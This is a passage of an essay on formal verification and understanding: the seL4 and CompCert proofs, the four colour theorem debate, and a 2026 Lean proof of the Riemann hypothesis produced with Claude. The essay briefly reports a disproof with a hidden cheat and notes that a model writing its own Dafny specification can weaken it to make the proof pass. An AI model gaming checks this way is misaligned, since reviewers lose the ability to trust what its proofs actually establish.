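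This defence requires people to understand Lean, but not the proof. That matters for proofs too long to read, and for results as important as the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026. The Collatz disproof gives the defence some support, since reviewers could see the cheat in the proof once they looked. But it was an easy case, because a sudden answer to a famous open problem invites suspicion, and Kumar was not trying to keep the trick hidden for long. The bet can't measure the worst outcome either, because the sceptic loses his $256 if a false proof passes and nobody finds the flaw within the year.

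## What was proved about seL4 and CompCert, and who understood it

A sound checker guarantees that a proof proves its theorem, so the value of a large verification depends on what the theorem states and assumes. Two of the best-known large verifications are those of seL4, an operating-system microkernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. A microkernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, reduced to as little code as possible. Everything else, including device drivers and file systems, runs on top of it as ordinary programs. This limits the damage a mistake in a driver can do, but a mistake in the microkernel can still corrupt anything on the machine.

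A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA and its partners used Isabelle to prove that the seL4 microkernel's C code does only what a written specification allows (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). They knew of no earlier proof like this for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

### Three descriptions of one microkernel

The team described seL4 at three levels of detail. The abstract specification uses sets, lists, trees and functions to describe what each operation does, and leaves some choices open. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote it as a working Haskell program, and a tool translated that program into Isabelle. The C code runs on real machines. Programmers wrote it by hand from the Haskell version because they could tune C for speed and C did not need Haskell's large support software.

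The levels differ in how they treat scheduling, the choice of which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread or the idle thread, which does no work. The executable specification searches queues of threads from the highest priority down and takes the first ready thread. The C code carries out this search with arrays and pointers.

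The levels are connected by refinement, which means that the more abstract system allows everything the more detailed one can do. The priority scheduler refines the abstract scheduler because it always makes one of the permitted choices. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would refine it too, although no program would ever run. The proof excludes this scheduler only because the C code also refines the executable specification, so a person who reads only the abstract specification can't rely on anything about priorities.

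The team proved refinement step by step, using a method called forward simulation. In this method, a relation R(σ, s) means that the abstract state σ and the detailed state s represent the same situation. For every detailed step from s to s′, and every σ with R(σ, s), there must be an abstract step from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′). If the initial states are related, repeating the argument covers runs of any length. The steps include those of user programs, which the model allows to make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

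The team proved that the machine running the C code refines the machine running the executable specification, which in turn refines the machine running the abstract specification. It follows that the machine running the C code also refines the one running the abstract specification. The team also proved that, if the theorem's assumptions hold, the microkernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or enters an infinite loop.

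The table gives the sizes in 2009, in lines. The last column counts the proof that links each level to the one above it.

| Level | Source program | Size in Isabelle | Invariants | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | about 75 | none |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 |

Including libraries and generated proofs, the seL4 proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

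People can rely on the theorem without reading those lines, but to know what it guarantees, someone has to read the abstract specification. At 4,900 lines, the specification is more than half as long as the C code. Klein and colleagues call it one third of the size, but they are comparing it with the 15,000 lines that the C code occupies in Isabelle. The specification is easier to read than the C code mainly because it leaves out detail, using trees and sets where the C code has linked records and packed bits.

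### What one system call requires

A program in seL4 can act on an object only if it holds a capability for that object, an unforgeable token that determines what the holder may do with it. Capabilities for free memory are called untyped capabilities. A program that holds one can use a system call to *retype* the memory into a new object, such as a thread's record or a page table. A page table controls what memory a program can reach.

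Retyping memory is dangerous if something still refers to an old object there. Suppose a program created a thread in that memory, and another program still has a capability for it. If the microkernel then builds a page table in the same place, a later change to the "thread" will overwrite part of the page table, which could give a program access to memory that isn't its own.

Searching the whole machine for leftover references would be slow. Instead, seL4 keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and checks only whether the untyped capability has any children in it. This takes one comparison of pointers. The team had to prove that such a small local test settles a question about the entire system. Their simplified account of the argument uses four invariants:

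- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere in memory.
- Any capability for an object in a block of untyped memory descends from the untyped capability for that block.
- Any untyped capability for a smaller part of the block also descends from it.
- If one object refers to another, the second holds a reference that leads back to the first, directly or indirectly.

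If the untyped capability has no children, then no capability exists for any object in the block, since any such capability would have to be a descendant of the untyped one. Without a capability, an object in the block cannot contain references to other objects. Nothing elsewhere can refer to it either, because it would then hold a reference back. The microkernel can therefore reuse the memory safely.

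That argument covers only the moment of the test. The team also had to prove that retyping and every other operation preserve all of the more than 150 invariants, and that the pointer comparison correctly tests for children. The tree exists only in the abstract specification. The executable specification stores it as a linked list with level information, so the relation R must state when a list represents a tree, and further invariants must guarantee that the list is in order.

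### Integrity and confidentiality

Even a careful reader of seL4's abstract specification would struggle to tell whether one program could tamper with another. The team later proved security properties of the specification and used refinement to show that they also hold for the C code.

To use these theorems, one first sorts threads and objects into labelled groups, then writes a policy listing which groups may read from, write to or send messages to which others. The integrity theorem guarantees that a program's calls change only what the policy authorises. A companion theorem, authority confinement, guarantees that a group never gains more authority than the policy gives it, provided the policy does not let groups hand capabilities to one another. A policy is far easier to read than the specification because it may have only a handful of labels, even when one label covers thousands of objects.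 The two proofs took 7.4 person-months in total. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving the theorems directly about the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot read what it has no authority to read, was harder to prove. The theorem compares two runs, because a single run does not show what a program has learned. The starting states of the two runs agree on everything that the policy allows to influence a given group, but may differ in any other way. After each step, the group must still be unable to tell the two runs apart.

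Ordinary refinement does not preserve this kind of secrecy. If a specification allows a variable to become either 0 or 1, an implementation could set it based on another program's secret bit and still refine the specification. The team therefore had to replace the open choices visible to user programs with definite ones. They also changed the scheduler to rotate between groups in a fixed order, because its choice of which group to run next could previously depend on what other groups were doing. The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months, about half of it spent on the new specification and the proofs that had to change with it.

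### What the theorems assume, and what they cover in 2026

The correctness theorem assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes. The team also assumed, without proof, that the handwritten assembly code is correct, including the code that saves and restores registers when the processor switches between programs. They assumed the same of the operations that clear the processor's caches and the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the system.

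Some devices can write to memory directly, without going through the microkernel. The security proofs assume that this direct access is turned off. The confidentiality theorem also requires that all interrupts except the timer's be disabled, so a driver has to check its device repeatedly for new events.

The confidentiality theorem covers almost no timing channels, because the formal models do not represent time. If one program's activity affects how long another's memory accesses take, the second program may learn a secret without breaking any rule in the model. The models also omit most cache state, a common source of such timing differences. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that seL4 has covert channels that the theorem does not cover. A separate analysis calculated an upper limit of 436 microseconds for a system call on the test board, where the longest observed time was 81 microseconds.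 This limit helps engineers who need a prompt response, but it does not prevent a program from learning secrets from timing differences below it.

The proofs apply only to particular builds of seL4 for particular processors. The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the project, lists these builds and their proofs in *Verified Configurations*. For the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board, the list includes proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and a proof about the compiled binary. No verified configuration covers start-up, debugging interfaces, or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach. Proofs for the extensions that give seL4 better real-time scheduling are still in progress.

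The page also describes the security proofs for 64-bit Arm as unfinished, but the seL4 Foundation has since announced that the company Proofcraft completed the last one, which covers confidentiality. In March, Heiser (2026), a co-author of both seL4 papers, expected this to happen by the middle of the year. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists correct compilation as a result for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but not for 64-bit Arm. Users who rely on the newest security proof therefore still seem to have to trust that their compiler is correct, as all seL4 users did in 2009.

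### What people had to understand

The team spent about 2.2 person-years developing seL4 and about 20 proving it correct. Of those 20, about nine went into general tools and libraries, eight into the proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and three into the proof about the C code. Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying another microkernel with the same methods would take only about six person-years.

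Around 80% of the work on the first of the two refinement proofs went into invariants. Many of these came from trying to prove a simpler property, that every reference in use points to an object of the expected type. Isabelle could often prove automatically that an operation preserved this property, but not when the operation removed or retyped objects. The team had to work out why those operations were safe. The explanation relied on facts about capabilities and the tree, and each became a new invariant that the whole microkernel had to preserve.

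Some of the team's beliefs turned out to be false. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes concerned bugs. Programmers had left out checks on users' input, or wrongly assumed that something was always true. Testing and student projects had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof about that code exposed another 144. Most of these were shallow, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared a value from the interrupt controller with zero, although the controller uses 255 to signal that there is no interrupt.

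The designers also made seL4 easier to reason about from the start. They kept shared data to a minimum and moved drivers out of the microkernel. Most system calls check for every possible error before changing anything, so they never have to undo a half-finished operation. Interrupts can take effect only at a few chosen points. The programmers avoided some features of C, including taking the address of a local variable. Writing the design in Haskell before C made hidden changes to shared data easier to notice. New programmers who experimented directly in C repeatedly broke invariants without noticing.

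Maintaining the proof also requires knowledge of the design. A program reruns all the proofs after each change and identifies the parts that fail, but people must work out what should replace them. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message once and then disappear, changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify. The microkernel had to create and delete capabilities in situations that the old invariants had excluded, and some of the conditions needed for this turned out not to hold. This fits Naur's view that a program depends on its programmers' theory of how it works. In at least one case, that theory also simplified a change, because an invariant reduced a patch of about 20 lines to one.

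A user of seL4 can rely on these proofs after reading a policy or a specification, but the people who built seL4 had to understand it in far more detail than testing alone would have required.

### A compiler with a part that nobody needs to understand

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, wrote most of the CompCert C compiler in Rocq. They proved that any assembly code CompCert produces from a C program with a well-defined meaning does only what that program allows.

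A program can have any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, so a compiler has to decide which variables share a register and which go to slower memory. This is called register allocation. Good allocators use complicated rules of thumb, and proving one correct would tie the proof to those rules. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Silvain Rideau and Leroy, 2010) describes an alternative in which an unproved allocator produces an allocation and a validator checks it. Rideau and Leroy proved in Rocq that whenever the validator accepts, the program after allocation behaves like the program before it.

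The validator works backwards through the code and records which register must hold which variable. Suppose the program computes t := x + 1, then u := t + x, and returns u. The allocator puts x in register r1 and t in r2, then reuses r1 for u. The resulting code is r2 := r1 + 1, then r1 := r2 + r1. At the end, r1 must hold u. Before the second instruction, r2 must therefore hold t and r1 must hold x. Before the first, r1 must hold x, which it does, so the validator accepts.

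If the allocator wrongly puts t in r1 as well, the code becomes r1 := r1 + 1, then r1 := r1 + r1. The second instruction requires both t and x, but the first has overwritten x, so the validator rejects the result and compilation stops. A bug in the allocator can therefore stop compilation, but it cannot produce a wrong program. A programmer can replace the allocator with a better one without understanding the old one or changing the proof. Somebody still had to understand why the validator's test is sufficient, but that reason is much simpler than the allocator's choices.

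Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah independently tested CompCert and other compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes their tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs with a definite meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

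CompCert also had wrong-code bugs at first, but they were in parts without a proof. The researchers found none in its proved optimising stages, though they found many in the optimising stages of the other compilers. After the developers fixed the unproved parts, the researchers tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong-code bugs. Random testing cannot prove that no bugs remain, but these results are good evidence that the proof prevented a kind of mistake that ordinary development did not.

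The seL4 team considered using CompCert so that they would no longer have to trust GCC. CompCert compiled the microkernel after minor changes, but the result crashed at first because the linking instructions relied on GCC-specific behavior. The two theorems also did not match. seL4 deliberately breaks some rules of standard C, for instance by turning integers into pointers, and as Klein and colleagues understood it, CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs that follow those rules.

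They used translation validation instead, which checks each output of a compiler rather than proving the compiler correct. Their tool uses a detailed model of the Arm processor to work out what each function in GCC's binary does. It converts this description and the C function's meaning in Isabelle into a common form, then uses two automatic provers to check that the binary function refines the C function. With GCC set to optimise lightly, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly, which the team had already assumed to be correct. With the usual, heavier optimisation, it worked for 214 of 266 functions in 2014.

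This meant trusting the validation tool, the two provers and the processor model instead of the whole compiler. Nobody had to understand why GCC had rearranged the code as it did. The work took about two person-years, but it relied on the invariants from the earlier proof to handle code that breaks the C standard.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Language models can already do some of the work of proving software correct. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 11 programming-contest problems. The models had to write both the program and its specification in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove automatically that the program meets the specification. The programmer supplies hints, such as loop invariants, to help the verifier.

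Almost every attempt failed when the models received only the problem. When the prompt also included an outline of the program and the models could try again after seeing the verifier's error messages, Google's Gemma 4-31B produced verified programs for 10 of the 11 problems and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B for 9.

A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by writing a weak one. For example, the specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be as long as the input. Erfan and colleagues therefore also ran the verified programs on test cases from programmers who had worked on the same problems. For seL4, people guarded against a weak specification by writing and reading it themselves, and by proving that it had the security properties they wanted.

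The contest problems are also much smaller than a microkernel. Every operation in seL4 has to preserve the invariants about capabilities, while a loop invariant only has to hold for its own loop. Success on 11 short problems is therefore weak evidence that a model could find 150 invariants that fit together. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs in Stérin and Forster's experiment come from a larger development, but people had already stated the lemmas, and the subject was mathematics rather than systems software.

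These results suggest that people could write less of the proofs once the statements are fixed. The published figures for seL4 do not separate the effort of finding an invariant from the effort of proving it, so they cannot show how much work would remain. Automatic repair could also reduce the effort of making a change such as adding reply capabilities. But if a model repaired the invariants and the team only confirmed that the checker accepted them, the team would gradually lose track of why memory was safe to reuse, even though the microkernel's theorem would still be proved.

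## Proofs that pass the checker before anyone understands them

The seL4 team initially understood its own proof, but mathematicians have argued since 1976 about proofs that nobody has ever followed in full.

### The four colour theorem

In that year Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, if countries that share a border must have different colours. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could delete that country and colour the smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, which leaves one for the deleted country.

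Appel and Haken extended this argument to nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of countries. They showed by hand that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that the map could contain none of them. The largest arrangements had a ring of 14 countries around them. Such a ring has 199,291 colourings even if one ignores which colour is which, and that is too many to check by hand.

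In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem but argued that Appel and Haken's proof had changed what mathematicians counted as proof and made some mathematical knowledge rest on experience. Earlier proofs, he said, had been convincing, formalisable and surveyable. He granted that this one was convincing and that a formal version presumably existed, but no mathematician had surveyed the computer's part. Mathematicians believed it because the computer run had succeeded and they had reason to think the machine reliable, much as a physicist trusts a well-run experiment. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but in both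 cases it is only evidence that the source is reliable.

In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller gave what is probably the best reply. He argued that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but surveying it doesn't make it one. On his view, computers give people another way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. The same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that long hand calculations had always depended on trusting whoever did them. The history of the four colour theorem supports this reply. Alfred Kempe published a fully surveyable proof of it in 1879, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

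Later work made the theorem harder to doubt. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new proof in 1997 with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that Rocq checked in full. Accepting the theorem now means trusting a small general-purpose kernel instead of programs that Appel and Haken wrote for their own proof. But a computer still has to work through hundreds of cases, and better checking has done little to explain why four colours suffice. Teller's reply addresses whether people can know that the theorem is true, which was only part of Tymoczko's discomfort.

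### What readers do for a proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes trustworthy mainly after its proof is published, by surviving the scrutiny of colleagues who read it, lecture on it, simplify it, use it in their own work and connect it with other results. They thought nobody would do this for a proof that one particular program meets its specification, because the proof would be long, dull and of no use elsewhere. They concluded that formal verification could not do for software what proof does for mathematics.

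CompCert is evidence against that conclusion. Few people read its proof unless their work requires it, yet years of random testing found no wrong-code bugs in the optimising stages that the proof covers. A sound kernel turned out to be another way to filter out mistakes, but it doesn't simplify a proof or connect it with other results, as colleagues can.

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, thought the purpose of mathematics was human understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance it, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. He thought people were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with it.

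In the 1970s Thurston proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians began to leave the field. As he saw it, his papers recorded the results but did not pass on the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people to think about them as he did, and that field grew. If he was right, a proof that nobody can learn from may even do harm, because people are no longer drawn to the problem by the chance to solve it first.

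### What Alpöge released

The Riemann hypothesis was a much greater prize than the four colour theorem. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend this function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

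This matters because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most (√x · ln x) / (8π) once *x* is at least 2,657. For *x* equal to a million, that limit is about 550, and the estimate is about 130 higher than the true count of 78,498. Anyone with a computer can test one value of *x* this way, but the hypothesis covers all of them.

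On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page statement on his website claiming a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, after about six weeks of concentrated work that began on 6 October. He released a library of Lean files instead of a paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

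He openly admitted how little of the argument he had mastered. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's part, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admitted to a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He told doubters to rely on the Lean code.

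The Lean and Mathlib communities describe the library as having 17 million lines. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and mathematician Paul-Olivier Dehaye's *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026) gives 17,507,967 lines. The two exact counts differ by less than 1%. Percentages of the original library below use 17,374,215 unless they come from Dehaye's figures.

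Many reports also repeated that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge withdrew the claim on 23 November. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said the figure was a joke, that he finds very large numbers funny and that he had not expected anyone to take it literally. He said he had not wanted to attach a badly written paper to such a famous problem and did not think he could write a readable one. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

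### What the checks covered

One day after the release, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, endorsed a joint statement by their communities. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describe the log as it stood on 22 November.

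| Possible fault | Check | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some files do not compile | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 | No errors | HeadTopics |
| The tested proof does not come from the published files | Rebuild on an isolated machine without a network | The same 61.5 billion bytes | ENTER.CO |
| Hostile code interferes with the kernel | Checkers read an inert export of the proof | Accepted | Mint |
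| A kernel accepts a false step | nanoda and con-leche read the full export | Accepted, in about 28 and 3 minutes | HeadTopics |
| The same | lean4lean checked each file | All passed, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on steps | HeadTopics |
| The proof assumes what it should prove | List of every axiom used | Only Lean's three standard axioms | HeadTopics |
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Two tools compared the five main theorems with the intended statements | All five match | *Гипотеза Римана* |

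Two further runs with Lean's official kernel had not finished by 22 November, although that kernel had already accepted every file separately. After the summer's soundness bugs, agreement among several kernels was stronger evidence than acceptance by one. The communities also pointed out that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. As with any verified checker, this guarantee depends on an assumption about the logic itself.

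No kernel could check whether the theorem at the end of the library was the Riemann hypothesis as Riemann meant it, so people had to read a definition. Fortunately, it was short and had been written before the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one there. The exception for 1 keeps that value out of the theorem.

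Alpöge's library proves the hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it, so neither he nor Claude could have weakened the statement. Sutherland also checked whether the library could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test because a faulty definition of the zeta function would be unlikely to give the right theorems about primes.

The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for instance, how many primes end in 1 and how many end in 3. It does not cover every function to which mathematicians have extended Riemann's conjecture.

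Together these checks make a mistake very unlikely. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understood it yet. Alpöge's employer had gone public on the stock market the day before his announcement, but nobody had to take his word for the result. The recipients of Necula and Lee's packet filters didn't have to trust the people who supplied them either, though those proofs fitted into a kilobyte.

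### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge suspected that much of the library was unnecessary, and others soon began to cut it. According to Dehaye, the Lean community had removed about a fifth by 26 November, reducing it from 17,507,967 lines to 13,737,791. The library is still too long for anyone to read.

Rewriting shortened the proof far more. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two new editions proving the same five theorems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives about 300,000 lines for the edition meant for reading and about 76,000 for the compact one, not counting comments and blank lines. The compact edition is less than 0.5% as long as the original. Dehaye counts 477,927 lines for the readable edition, probably because he includes comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo,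 announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact edition and that the tools had found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

Progress then slowed. Contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition by the morning of 27 November, but it remained at about 480,000 lines. The number of definitions and theorems on which the final result depends fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, who took these figures from an AI agent he uses to follow the project, thinks the effort had become stuck and needed a bigger step. This is plausible, because contributors can delete an unused lemma without knowing what the proof is about, but they need an idea to replace a long argument with a short one.

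### Explaining the argument

Rubinstein has also been turning the proof into ordinary mathematics, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. A draft dated 22 November had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which describes the situation around the start of December, reports that he had since published a 15-step analysis of the basic argument. One of its central ideas compares how divisible certain objects are with how large they can be.

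If a nonzero whole number is divisible by 1,024, it must be at least 1,024 in size. Showing that the number is also smaller than 5,000 therefore limits how divisible it can be. The proof uses a similar argument with far more complicated objects, which it constructs so that a large error in the estimate of the primes would make them highly divisible. Because their size is limited, the error must be limited too.

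The chain of theta lifts strengthens this effect. Each extra link adds to the divisibility, but the cost of controlling the chain grows with the square of its length. A toy inequality shows how such a trade-off can lead to a square root. Let *r* be the error in the count of primes up to *x*, let *m* be the number of links, and suppose that

m · r ≤ x + m², and therefore r ≤ x/m + m.

For *x* equal to a million, a single link shows only that the error is at most 1,000,001, which is useless, and a million links give the same limit. A thousand links bring it down to 2,000. In general the best choice of *m* is √x, which gives an error of at most 2√x. The real inequality is much more complicated, but the chain length Claude proposed was also a square root, and the Riemann hypothesis requires an error of roughly √x.

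A reader who has followed this can say what would happen if the chain were ten times longer, which is one of the abilities Hills requires for understanding. She still could not say why theta lifts make anything divisible, or why the cost grows as it does. Those answers take up most of the proof. In attempts to write out the whole proof, a project called rh-lean-roadmap published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page version. AI systems did much of the writing, and Root.cz notes that nobody had yet independently reviewed either text in full.

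Applying the method to a new case would test understanding better than any summary. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, announced that it had extended the proof to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. A check published the next day confirmed that the extension's code compiles and relies on three declared axioms beyond the usual ones. These axioms stand for published theorems, and someone still has to confirm that they match those theorems exactly. Even if they do, the extension will be weak evidence that people understand the method, because an AI system may have adapted it.

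### Whether it counts as a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a 17-million-line file nobody can follow is not a proof in the full sense, even if it passes the checker. In their view, proof differs from other ways of supporting a claim because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians routinely trust one another, but in principle any of them can check the argument alone. For that to be possible, people must be able to grasp the proof and pass it on, and neither is possible with such a file.

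De Toffoli and Duede anticipate the reply that formal proofs are the gold standard. Many mathematicians hold this view, and think ordinary proofs succeed, despite gaps and small mistakes, because they could in principle be turned into formal ones. De Toffoli and Duede answer that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs gives mathematicians a reason to reconsider what they want from a proof, and to make intelligibility part of their ideal.

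The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects disappointed reactions that several mathematicians gave to the press. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first.

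Others hold that the truth of the hypothesis is settled and that the explanation can come later. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the verdict of Lean's checkers the closest thing to confirmation available for now. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London agrees with the critics that knowing a proof exists is not the same as understanding it. But in WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he said that mathematicians working together could shorten the argument to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. The joint statement that certified the proof also looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

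De Toffoli and Duede's point about testimony is weaker than it looks. A sceptic does not have to take the word of Alpöge, Sutherland or the Lean FRO, since she can download the files and run a checker, or write one. She still depends on software and hardware, as Tymoczko said of the four colour theorem. Teller's reply to him still holds, and kernels with several independent authors deserve more trust than a program that two mathematicians wrote in 1976.

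Their definition also has an awkward consequence. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra, has a proof of well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors. Probably no one has read them all. De Toffoli and Duede can reply that different people have understood the different parts, and that people may come to understand the Riemann proof in the same way as explanations accumulate. But then the hypothesis would go from unproved to proved without any new evidence that it is true, which would be a confusing way to use the word "proved".

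It is clearer to say that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved and that people do not yet understand why it is true. Radziwiłł's complaint is justified whatever one calls the files, and so is the complaint that Alpöge left the explaining to others. The rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, reflect both concerns by requiring publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

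A draft proof announced the same day may be the opposite case, because Alessandro Maria Masullo presumably understands his argument but nobody yet knows whether it is correct. He wrote the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it, hours after Alpöge's release. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it.

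### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

An AI-generated proof can become understandable much faster than Alpöge's. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is the conjecture that for some number *c* below 1, no zero of the zeta function has a real part above *c*. The full Riemann hypothesis, which is stronger, puts *c* at 1/2. A larger *c* makes estimates less exact. With *c* at 0.9, an estimate of the number of primes up to a trillion could be off by around 60 billion, instead of around a million (ignoring logarithms). But Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

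By 19 October, less than two weeks after the announcement, number theorists understood the proof. Mathematicians had expected such a result to need new concepts, but it needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł, who were among those working to understand the proof, had developed some of those ideas, so they could recognise them and only had to learn how the proof combined them.

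Alpöge's proof draws on so many parts of number theory that few people could know all of them, and he published it in a form that hid its structure. So how hard a proof is to understand depends little on whether an AI system found it, and more on whether somebody already knows the mathematics it uses. Experts may take months to explain a proof that spans many specialities, even if a checker accepts it in three minutes.

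### How checking helped people understand

The kernels made it much safer to look for an explanation, although their checks gave no insight into prime numbers. In the week after the release, contributors to the Lean project merged more than 6,000 changes, at times 460 an hour, too fast for any group of referees to read. A contributor who suspects that a lemma is unnecessary can delete it and use the checker to see whether the final theorem still passes. If it does, the theorem does not need the lemma, so everyone else can ignore it.

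Sernau and colleagues could take much greater risks for the same reason. They replaced almost the entire text of a proof that nobody fully understood, which would normally be reckless. People shortening a long informal proof may drop a condition that matters, and the mistake can go unnoticed, as Kempe's did. Here anyone could confirm within days that the new editions prove the same five theorems. Rubinstein and others could then study an argument less than one-fiftieth as long as the original without wondering whether the shortening had broken it.

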